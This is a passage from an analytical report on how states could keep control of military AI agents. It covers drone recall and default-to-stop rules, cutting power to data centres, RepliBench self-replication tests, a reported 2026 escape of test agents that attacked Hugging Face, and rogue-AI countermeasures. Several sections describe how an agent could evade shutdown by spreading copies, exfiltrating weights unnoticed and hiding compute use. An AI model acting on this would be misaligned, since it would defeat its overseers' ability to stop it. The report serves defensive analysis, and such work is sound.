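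That is plenty for recognising vehicles, since a network for this job may have ten million parameters or so, but far too little for the largest models. American companies rarely publish the size of theirs, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, over 60 times what the small Jetson can hold. Jetson Thor, a much stronger computer for robots that Nvidia began selling in 2025, has 128 gigabytes, which is still too little.

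Speed is a separate limit. A language model produces text in short pieces, and the chip has to read every parameter the model uses for each one. The small Jetson can read about 100 gigabytes a second. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, so it can produce at most 25 pieces a second, or roughly 20 words. This is fast enough to interpret a written order, but slow for comparing hundreds of possible plans while the drone flies at 100 km an hour.

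A small drone's battery can power a small computer but not a large one. Suppose a quadcopter has a 200 watt-hour battery and needs 400 watts to hover, so it can fly for 30 minutes. The small Jetson draws up to 25 watts, which shortens the flight by less than two minutes. Thor draws up to 130 watts, which shortens it by about seven. One of Nvidia's eight-processor servers could hold Kimi K2, but it weighs more than a person, and at full load it draws around 14 kilowatts, which would empty the battery in under a minute.

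Smaller models keep improving, and some can now do things that only much larger ones could do two or three years ago. A drone in 2028 may therefore run a model as capable as a large one from 2025. Models on remote computers will have improved too, so the drone may still be at a disadvantage against an enemy whose data links work.

A larger vehicle avoids most of these limits. On the uncrewed ship Defiant, a 14-kilowatt server would use less than 2% of the generators' combined output. An AI agent on such a ship could plan for weeks without a data link, as long as the fuel and the server lasted. Nobody is known to have put such an agent on a ship like this.

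### Which functions can move on board

The table sorts the main functions by how well a small drone could perform them on its own with 2026 hardware. The ratings are judgements based on the calculations and cases above.

| Function | On a small drone without an outside link | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Yes | Damage or bad weather |
| Following a target that a person chose | Yes | Smoke, cover, similar objects nearby |
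| Navigating without satellites | Often | Ground without landmarks |
| Recognising and choosing targets | In simple cases | Decoys, civilians, old information |
| Coordinating with nearby drones | Partly | Short-range links between them |
| Planning a campaign | No | Memory, power and news from elsewhere |
| Commanding many units | No | A link to each unit |

Nearby drones can share targets over short-range radio, which is harder to jam than a long link because the signal arrives stronger, but they still need that radio link. Kott, Thomas and colleagues warned that agents that rely on a link for swarming, commands or remote computing would be "severely impaired" when they lost it.

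Choosing targets without a data link also becomes harder with time. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones could recognise a tank but could not determine whether it belonged to the formation the commander approved. Someone who had watched the tanks move could tell them over a link.

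More on-board computing wouldn't solve this, because the drone lacks information that only others have. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines reports from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, listening posts, allied intelligence and civilians who send sightings through a chatbot. It also tracks whose drone is where, which matters when Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS expects such software to one day make decisions across the whole process, from finding a target to choosing the weapon.

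A state could have drones that complete an attack alone but depend on a distant AI agent for orders about where to go and what to look for. If that agent became misaligned, the state could disconnect it from the drones. Drones already on their way would finish their missions, but new ones would need orders from somewhere else. The state would lose this option if it sent each drone out with standing orders for several days, or put the planning agent on a ship of its own.

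### The recall dilemma

A weapon that keeps working when an enemy jams its data link will also keep working when its own state cuts the link to stop it. If the designers also removed the receiver, as they did at Zaporizhzhia, the state can't order the drone to turn back, and it will hit its target even if a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch.

Losing contact makes it harder for a state to coerce an agent as well as to disable it. Until the link returns, the state can't send the agent a threat, make it a new offer or assure it that coming home is safe. The agent may still follow rules it received before it left.

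The same problem arises with software. Kott and colleagues, the NATO group that designed a defensive cyber agent, provided for a remote controller who could watch the agent, change its actions and update its code, but they acknowledged that this would often be impossible. They also wanted the agent to hide, since enemy malware would try to destroy it. That could make it hard for its own side to find if it starts deleting the wrong files.

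The White House memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it. Monitoring during an attack requires a working data link, which an enemy will try to break. But the American targeting doctrine that NDTV reported on leaves room for complete autonomy.

The state can still restrain any weapon that has to return for fuel, such as a Reaper, by withholding supplies. A one-way drone never returns, so the state has to control it before launch or by radio.

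### Keeping some control without a constant link

A time limit is the simplest measure to build. A timer disarms the warhead or shuts off the motor after a set period, even if nobody can communicate with the weapon. It also limits how far the weapon can travel. At 100 km an hour, a drone with a 30-minute timer can reach anything within 50 km of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. A 10-minute timer cuts the range to about 17 km and the area to a ninth.

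For a small drone, the battery already sets such a limit, so a timer adds little. It adds much more on a ship that can sail for weeks, or on an armed robot that waits at a crossroads with its motors off. But the timer may stop the weapon just before the enemy arrives, and someone then has to go out under fire to reset it.

Area limits are less dependable under jamming. If a drone loses satellite navigation and its position estimate is off by 1.8 km, it will misplace the edge of the permitted area by the same distance. A cheap clock, by contrast, is off by only a few seconds a day. A state that expects heavy jamming should therefore rely more on time limits than on area limits, or leave a wide margin around towns.

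A default-to-stop rule goes further and makes the weapon break off its attack if it receives no signal for a set time. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a milder version, in which an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. A drone in its final dive would still have to break off under this version, because an explosion is irreversible.

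Such a rule can make an army's attacks much less effective. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 60 lose their link on the way, and half of those that continue hit a proper target. The army gets 20 hits with the rule and 50 without it. An enemy that learns about the rule has a strong reason to buy more jammers, because jamming a drone's link now has the same effect as an order from its own state to turn back.

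Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often a drone out of contact hits something it shouldn't. If it does so once in 100 flights and hits a proper target once in two, the rule is worthwhile only if a wrongful hit does at least 50 times as much harm as a proper hit does good. That may well be true over a city, but soldiers would probably switch the rule off over a trench line with no civilians for miles. However, the calculation uses an average error rate, and a faulty software update could raise that rate for every drone at once, before anyone had measured it. That is a reason to keep the rule at least until a new version of the software has flown many missions.

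A recall signal can also be far harder to jam than video. A video stream needs perhaps 5 million bits a second, while a coded order to stop could be sent at 100. If the same transmitter sends both across the same band, each bit of the order lasts 50,000 times as long, and the receiver can add up its energy over that time. A jammer needs roughly 50,000 times the power to block it. In open air, a jammer that blocked the video up to 10 km away would block the order only within 10 km ÷ √50,000, or about 45 metres. Real equipment would do much worse, because a strong jammer can overload a receiver and hills block both signals. Even so, a drone that flies without a pilot can still listen for an order to stop.

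The drone could receive a recall order without transmitting anything, so listening for one wouldn't reveal its position. It would need an antenna, a receiver and a secret code to verify that the order is genuine. Each drone should have its own code. Otherwise, an enemy who captured one drone could recall the others. This adds some weight and cost, and it gives the enemy one more thing to attack.

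If the agent were misaligned, the receiver would also have to work without the agent's cooperation. Kott, Thomas and colleagues suggested a two-tier system, with the weapons physically separate from the part that machine learning controls, so that even a rogue agent couldn't reach them. On a drone, the receiver could cut power to the fuse through a circuit that the agent's software can't change.

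Somebody still has to know that a recall order is needed. A ceasefire or a fault discovered in another drone would give the state a reason to recall a whole fleet, and a low-bandwidth signal would be enough to do it. But if a single drone targeted an ambulance after its video feed had failed, nobody would learn of it in time to send the order.

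## Can an agent that runs in data centres be starved of power and chips?

An AI agent too large for a vehicle's processors has to run on servers elsewhere, usually in a data centre. Cutting its links to its weapons would stop it directing them, but it would keep running, and could look for other links, until its servers lost power or broke down. How easily the state it belongs to could cause either depends mainly on how many buildings the agent runs in and whether anybody knows which ones.

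### One agent in one building

Suppose a planning agent runs in a single data centre, and the owner knows it is there. The site draws 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes, and normally gets its electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once and last 5 to 15 minutes, which is more than long enough for diesel generators to start. A large generator burns about 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need about 650,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker loads. Commercial operators commonly store enough for one to three days. After that, they depend on drivers who are willing to deliver more.

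Cooling can fail much sooner. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat. If its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water and the pumps stop while the processors are working, the water warms by 30 degrees in under two minutes, and the processors shut themselves down. Some sites also cool by evaporating water, and a site of this size could use 3.6 million litres a day.

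Processors wear out far more slowly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors. Faulty processors caused 148 of these and faults in the processors' memory caused another 72, for a total of 220 faults in about 2,400 processor-years, or 9% a year. The share that broke permanently was probably lower, because a restart clears some faults. Even if 9% did break permanently each year, half the processors would still work after seven years.

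The table gives typical figures for commercial sites, which vary a good deal.

| Supply | How long the site lasts without it |
|---|---|
| Grid electricity, with batteries only | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Grid electricity, with stored diesel | 1 to 3 days at full load |
| Circulating coolant | Minutes at most |
| Replacement processors | Years, if other parts hold out |

The last row is optimistic because pumps, fans and network switches fail too, and one broken pump can stop many processors at once.

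An agent doesn't need the whole building, though. Enough diesel to run a site at 100 megawatts for two days would last 200 days at 1 megawatt, which can power about 50 servers with eight processors each. An agent that could switch off everybody else's machines might therefore keep running for months after the power company disconnected the site.

The owner can cut the power much more quickly by opening the circuit breakers between the generators and the servers. When objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 and started a fire, firefighters shut off the generators as well as the mains supply, according to Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026). If software normally controls the breakers, somebody may have to open them by hand.

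A planning agent that runs in one building is also the one a state could coerce most easily, because its endurance is close to zero when someone is standing at the breakers. In the scored example of the drone unit, an agent with no endurance would comply if it estimated the chance of a cut-off at 0.5 or more. No agent in that example had a lower threshold.

The owner still has to decide to act. A commercial data centre serves thousands of customers, so switching off the whole building to stop one agent could also take a bank or a hospital's records offline. To switch off only the agent's servers, the owner has to know which ones they are. The Pentagon went 220 days without fully ending its use of Claude, which suggests that an army in the middle of a war might not cut the power.

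### What changes when the agent makes copies

Dubber and Lazar accept that a model in a single rack is as fragile as a single autonomous weapon. They argue that cyber agents escape the limits of logistics because an agent could send copies of itself to other networks. It could also split one model across machines in several countries and store each part more than once, so that the remaining machines could rebuild whatever defenders removed. Seizing one building or cutting one cable would then do little to stop the agent.

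An agent might come to copy itself because it discovers during a mission that copies help it to finish, or because its designers built in the ability. Some states may want a cyber version of the nuclear "dead hand" that would retaliate even if an attack cut the country off from the internet. This appeals particularly to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. A state that builds one has deliberately made an agent that survives being cut off, even by the state itself.

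A running copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 14 kilowatts for its server, wherever the server is, and somebody has to replace the parts that fail. Dubber and Lazar's claim that software escapes the need for fuel and maintenance is therefore true only of a file on a disk. By copying itself, the agent gets power and repairs from many owners who don't know they are supplying it. In Emerson's terms, it has found other sources, so its state can no longer withhold power and repairs by closing one account or opening one set of breakers.

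Removing every copy becomes very hard as the number grows. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and each search is independent of the others, they have a 37% chance of finding all 100 copies. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

Threats weaken as well. Suppose that all the copies do equal work and that the state can find and stop a fraction f of them at once. If the agent puts the chance of a cut-off at q, defiance in the scored example is worth 100 − 100qf points, compared with 50 for complying. The agent then complies only if:

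q × f ≥ 0.5

A state that can find 60% of the copies must convince the agent that the chance of a cut-off is at least 0.83. If it can find fewer than half, no threat is enough. This calculation favours the state because it assumes that the agent can't replace the copies it loses.

### How far a large model could spread

Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split across distant machines would run badly, because data takes time to travel between the parts, the parts have to wait for one another, and ordinary connections have too little bandwidth. If 20 machines each hold a twentieth of a model and a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the next machine, each short piece of text takes at least a second to produce. The agent then writes fewer than 3,000 words an hour on any one task. That is far too slow to fight off a defender in real time, but fast enough for an agent that runs once a night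 to make plans.

They reply that these are engineering problems and that companies and universities are already working on smaller models and better ways to coordinate machines. They expect a usable version to lag a few years behind what was possible in 2025, especially if a rich state pursued it.

A second objection is that defenders would notice such large files moving. At 100 million bits a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take 11 hours to transfer. Dubber and Lazar answer with four real data thefts, including the breach of the American health insurer Anthem, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without anyone raising the alarm in time. They also expect a careful agent to put full copies only where there is spare capacity, such as idle processor clusters or neglected cryptocurrency farms. Elsewhere it would leave programs of a few kilobytes that could fetch the full model later.

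The thefts show that a large model could be moved unnoticed, but running the copy is harder to hide. Servers that can hold such a model are expensive and scarce, and their owners usually monitor how heavily they are used. If a processor rents for $2.50 an hour, eight of them cost $480 a day, so somebody is either losing that income or paying the bill. Smaller models could run unnoticed in many more places but would be less capable.

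An agent's hardware needs also weaken the comparison with earlier malware. Critics say that autonomous agents would be too brittle to survive without supervision. Dubber and Lazar respond that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage with no ability to adapt. They add that network traffic follows published rules, so an agent has less to misread there than a drone has on a battlefield. But each worm was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could run on almost any office computer that had the right flaw, while an agent that needs eight of the best processors can run on far fewer machines.

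Damage on the scale Dubber and Lazar fear would also be new. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He identifies three characteristics that have largely confined them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though unequally. His point concerns how much harm an agent could do, and an agent that failed to bring down a power grid could still be very hard to remove.

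### From separate skills to lasting survival

*RepliBench* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-copying into several parts. An agent has to obtain a model's weights (its parameters), get computers to run them, pay for those computers and keep running. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It could rent servers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but it struggled with cloud companies' identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the best models' success rate on such tasks at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023.

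Those tests took place in controlled settings, but in July 2026 agents got out of one. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, so they probably did not intend to set themselves up elsewhere.

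The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. The incident suggests that an owner may need a week to learn that it should cut the power. A 500-gigabyte model can be copied out of a data centre in little more than an hour over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Neither the tests nor the attack comes close to showing that an agent could survive for years outside human control. Its copies would have to multiply at least as fast as people removed them. If each copy makes another every 10 days and defenders find it after 5 days on average, it leaves an average of half a successor, and after ten generations 1,000 copies dwindle to about one. If defenders take 20 days, each copy leaves two, and the number doubles every generation. Faster detection could therefore defeat an agent even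 if defenders never found every copy at the same moment. No public test seems to have measured, outside a laboratory, how fast agents copy themselves or how fast defenders remove them.

Many agents run only on their maker's servers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The spies used Claude through Anthropic's service, so the company could close their accounts.

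### Three last resorts

If an agent did spread around the world, a government might consider much cruder measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably carry out quickly and alone. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, assumed a much stronger agent than any described so far, one that threatened humanity or the survival of the US government and could keep going without human maintainers. He left out deterrence, coercion and local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he thought these were probably critical parts of a full strategy.

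The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The blast creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes voltage surges in wires and circuits. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may well offer similar protection. Nobody can find out how much would break without setting off a real pulse.

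The strongest fields would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 weapons to cover the 48 contiguous American states and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could wreck power grids, which might cut off the agent's power even if its processors survived, but people would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

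Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the agent from spreading and coordinating. One way is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes they announce to one another, so that data can no longer pass between their networks. Nearly all of those companies would have to act together, and most are probably outside the United States. Another way is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored addresses expired, but an agent that had saved the addresses it needed could still communicate without lookups.

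A government could also physically disconnect the network. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points, where networks meet, and key groups of undersea cables might disrupt most traffic. It could never disconnect every exchange and cable, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer points out that any of these shutdowns would only contain the agent. People would then have to hunt down its copies without the internet, while payments, emergency services and parts of the armed forces were failing.

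The third option is specialised AI, of which he describes two kinds that don't exist yet. The first, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time that the agent needed. This would leave the power supply alone, but it would also slow down or stop legitimate work on those machines. The second, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the agent and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while its target would have to use whatever processors it could find. But it might need as much freedom as the agent it was chasing, and then people could lose control of it too.

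Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but concludes that none of the three is reliable. He says that where a government can identify specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

Like a cut-off that silences nearby soldiers' radios along with the drones, the pulse and the internet shutdown take away supplies that people need at least as much as the agent does. An agent that understood this would have good reason to doubt that a government would go through with either.

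### Finding out what to switch off

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played senior American officials in a crisis called Robot Insurgency. The crisis began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

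The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They favoured preparing for a wider war with China if it had attacked, but wanted its help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had. They couldn't do both, but they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents, makes their worry about attribution look reasonable.

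The players also doubted that the government could shut the right things down. They didn't know which equipment was most vulnerable or how to take it offline safely, and much of it belonged to private companies, including some abroad. Some players suggested physical off-switches, which would still work if an agent had taken over the software. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and in one exercise for a way to communicate without a telephone network the agent might control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) says AI developers should also prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures.

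Such an exercise can reveal what officials would want to know, but not how likely the crisis is, because the organisers wrote the worldwide spread into the story. The players despaired in the second half partly because of that choice. If the story had placed the agents in two known buildings, the discussion would presumably have been much shorter.

### Power that outsiders cannot cut

Some new data centres generate their own electricity, often because a grid connection would take years. Most of them burn natural gas, which arrives by pipeline, and few could store much of it on site, so the gas company rather than the power company can cut off their supply. Solar panels would remove the dependence on gas, but if each square metre of panel yields 1 kilowatt-hour a day, a 100-megawatt site would need about 2.4 square kilometres of them, as well as batteries for the night.

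Small military nuclear reactors are meant to run for several years between refuellings, so stopping fuel deliveries would not soon cut power to a data centre attached to one. An executive order of May 2025 told the US Army to have such a reactor running at an American base by the end of September 2028. The Army already wants its bases to supply their most critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days without outside help. Command centres such as the one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado have their own generators behind blast doors.

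If an agent can be stopped only from outside, 14 days of supplies matter a good deal. In the scored example, they mean the state needs a 0.69 chance of a cut-off rather than 0.5. But a data centre with its own reactor or in a bunker still has breakers, and if a crew inside can reach them and is willing to open them, the agent lasts only a few seconds. A state that moves an agent into a bunker therefore depends heavily on the loyalty and judgement of a few people there, and it loses a great deal if it later automates their jobs.

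A data centre in orbit has no crew and runs on sunlight, so it doesn't depend on a power company or fuel depot. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025, and Google has said it plans to launch two prototypes of its own by early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so a 14-kilowatt server needs about 35 square metres of solar panels at 30% efficiency.

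An agent running in orbit would depend on communications and replacement hardware instead. It can't affect anything on Earth without a radio or laser link. The state can order its own ground stations to stop relaying the agent's messages, though a foreign station might continue. Satellites in low orbit also need propellant, most last only around five years, and nobody can visit to replace a failed processor. The operator can normally switch a satellite off by radio, but if the agent controlled the receiver, people couldn't reach a breaker to cut the power. They would have to jam the satellite, shoot it down or wait for it to fail. A separate circuit that cuts the power on a coded signal would help, as it would on a drone. Orbital data centres are still mostly plans, and the computers flown so far are far too small to run a large military agent.

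### Buildings that drones can reach

On the ground, data centres are easy targets. Kahn (2026), the AI editor of Fortune, notes that they have addresses that a drone can hit. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged a third in Bahrain. The guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop missiles.

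The drones damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* also reports damage to several server racks and cooling systems. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, physically separate groups of data centres within 100 km of one another, so that if one fails the others can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time.

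Six months later, the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers' data is permanently lost. A few cheap drones did this without help from anyone inside, and a state might want to do the same to an agent that had seized the building it runs in.

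Software with a copy on another continent survived the destruction of its building in the same strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups, even though Amazon could not restore the data in one zone. Those customers had permission, paid accounts and Amazon's help, none of which a fugitive agent would have.

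The American armed forces run an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud and have not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. Any army that relies on such services now has a strong reason to protect them. Hindustan Times reports proposals for underground sites and defences against drones, and notes that AI data centres are larger targets than the ones Iran hit. Keeping copies of a system in several places is probably cheaper than building underground.

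If the agent is misaligned, however, the state has to find and switch off every spare copy. An army can limit this problem by recording where each copy runs, posting a crew at each site and preventing the agent from making more copies. It could then stop an agent with copies in five bunkers by telephoning the five crews, provided that the telephones still worked and every crew agreed to switch off its copy.

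## When could military supply run without people?

Five crews can switch off an agent running in five bunkers only because the army still keeps crews there. If machines did all the work of supply, from mining ore to loading drones, nobody could stop an agent by refusing to work.

### One drone, traced back to the mine

A typical Ukrainian attack drone is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge, which a pilot steers into its target. People assemble these drones, and at the company Vyrii Industries one worker used to make four to six a day. Volynskyi (2026), in *A drone made every three minutes*, reports that the company has since divided the job into steps along an assembly line. At one drone every three minutes, an eight-hour shift produces 160, which would once have taken about 32 people. Robots could take over short, repeated steps more easily than the whole job. Near the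 front, soldiers with soldering skills do further work by hand, repairing and configuring the drones in workshops like the one described in ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026).

Ukraine's drone makers rely on parts from abroad. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study with trade data up to mid-2025, polled 30 manufacturers of drones and other uncrewed systems and found that 29 imported parts from China. Ukraine had no maker of drone motors in 2023. By 2025 a start-up called Motor-G was making nearly 100,000 a month, enough for 25,000 quadcopters. A target of 400,000 drones a month would require 1.6 million motors. Motor-G still imports its magnets, as The Kyiv Independent also reports, and much of its copper wire and machinery.

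Each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium magnets, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, and China produces about 90% of the world's supply of the main type. Ukraine has deposits of the rare-earth metals used in these magnets, but Russia occupies the land.

The flight controller, the circuit board that keeps the drone stable, may come from a Ukrainian workshop. Its processor is usually European and its motion sensors Japanese, but the chip that displays speed and battery level on the pilot's video comes only from China.

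The table traces the drone's supply chain back to its raw materials. The locations come from published studies, and the last column is based partly on how such plants generally work.

| Stage | Where it happens | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly | Ukraine | Fit, solder and test parts |
| Frame | Ukraine, often from imported carbon fibre | Cut and mould |
| Motors | Ukraine and China | Run and repair the winding machines |
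| Magnets | Mostly China | Run furnaces, finish and inspect |
| Battery | Packs in Ukraine, cells mainly from East Asia | Join cells into packs, run the cell plants |
| Chips | Europe, Japan, Taiwan, China and the US | Fix and adjust the machines |
| Mining and refining | Many countries, with much of the refining in China | Operate mines, refineries and trucks |

Ukraine could cut off an agent's supply of new drones by stopping Chinese magnets at its own border, even though it doesn't control the factories that make them. Governments of the countries where parts are made could also cut off the supply. In 2024 China restricted battery sales to Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration its batteries, according to War on the Rocks' *Mapping America’s Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026). CEPA's *Reality Check* reports that even manufacturers on the Pentagon's approved list still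 use Chinese sensors, motors and circuit boards. By November 2025 China was also limiting Ukraine's access to magnets, according to the British defence institute RUSI (2025).

A magnet embargo could take a long time to stop production, though, because magnets are easy to stockpile. At 400,000 quadcopters a month, a year's output would contain between 96 and 288 tonnes of magnets, which a dozen large trucks could carry. A buyer with enough money can also stop depending on a foreign supplier by buying production lines. Ukrainian manufacturers said Russian buyers had bought motor production lines in China and moved one factory to Russia, after which they no longer needed the Chinese supplier.

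### What it would take to need nobody

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would consist of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain all of it. It would qualify as self-sufficient if the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Copying themselves onto servers that people maintain would not count.

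An AI that knew how to maintain power stations would also need robots to do the work, and it might not have them if people were still doing the maintenance when they died. Cotra expects the gap between having the skill and having the robots to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would automate their own work as soon as they could.

A military agent could survive a cut-off with much less than this, because it has to keep going only until it has done what it set out to do, and it can use stocks in the meantime. A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, offers a more useful threshold for this case. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. Cotra observes that no major industry has reached this threshold yet. If nobody could do farm work, for example, the tractors would stand still and everyone would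 starve.

An agent might need only enough production to replace its losses. If it loses 20 drones a day, a factory that makes 20 a day without people will keep it supplied, even if the same factory made 160 a day when it had workers.

### Why two forecasters disagree

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, they disagree mainly about robots.

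Lee doubts that robots have good enough hands. Walking and even dancing are fairly easy for them, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which human hands judge using many touch sensors. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee concedes that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could make up for their poor hands by redesigning machines with bigger knobs.

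Lee is more worried about repair. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work, and fixing it, including making the parts, takes 20 hours of other robots' work. A fifth of all robot labour then goes into repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots do nothing but repair each other. In Ukraine, the Droid that held an intersection for 45 days needed a human crew every two days, which supports Lee's concern.

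They also disagree about how many robots would be needed. Cotra says factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If output starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, they will have built about 10 million in ten years and 100 million in a little over 13. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, so at that rate her ten years would be just about enough if the robots last. Lee's figure is 100 million to a billion, and he doesn't think today's models are good enough to count as the start of a trend. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to those numbers. He gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

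The last disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip plants can't keep up with demand. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

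Lee isn't sure that automation would speed the plants up much. He assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there for when something breaks. He expects the same in most industries, with a specialised robot doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person bringing it parts or fixing it. If he is right, factories could become very productive and still stop within days of losing their workers.

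Neither forecast comes from a model that others could check. Lee calls his a strong intuition, and Cotra's depends partly on how clever AI becomes, including whether it could invent tiny self-copying machines that do its work without ordinary robots. They largely agree that the things to watch are the quality of robot hands and the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Cotra would also like somebody to map the whole supply chain behind AI and count the people it needs.

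### Could an AI survive on what people left behind?

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Nobody would be left to run the power stations or make new processors, which he says last about five to seven years. An AI that cared about the distant future would therefore first have to make sure it could do all this work itself. That would take practice, and people would notice an AI running a chip plant or a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.

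The most direct reply is that the AI could run on salvaged equipment while it learned. Solar panels last 25 years or more, and homes and data centres hold vast numbers of processors it could take. Starting with one computer, a few panels and a couple of remotely controlled robots, it could collect parts, build more robots and add to its computing power. It could also choose simpler ways of making chips. Factories print the best chips with extremely complicated optical machines because these are fast. An electron beam can draw the same fine patterns, and although it is far slower, that may not matter to an AI that has decades.

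Relying on salvage would also be risky. Most power grids would fail within days or weeks, so the AI would need its solar panels and batteries working before then. Robots built from car parts by other makeshift robots might get clumsier with each generation, until none could do fine work. Starting with a thousand good robots instead of two would make this much less likely. A reader commenting on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* suggests that the easiest path to independence would be to keep some people around, possibly for generations.

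Heninger's argument also assumes that the AI cares whether it survives. He accepts that an AI without long-term goals might destroy both people and itself, though he thinks such an AI would have less reason to seek control.

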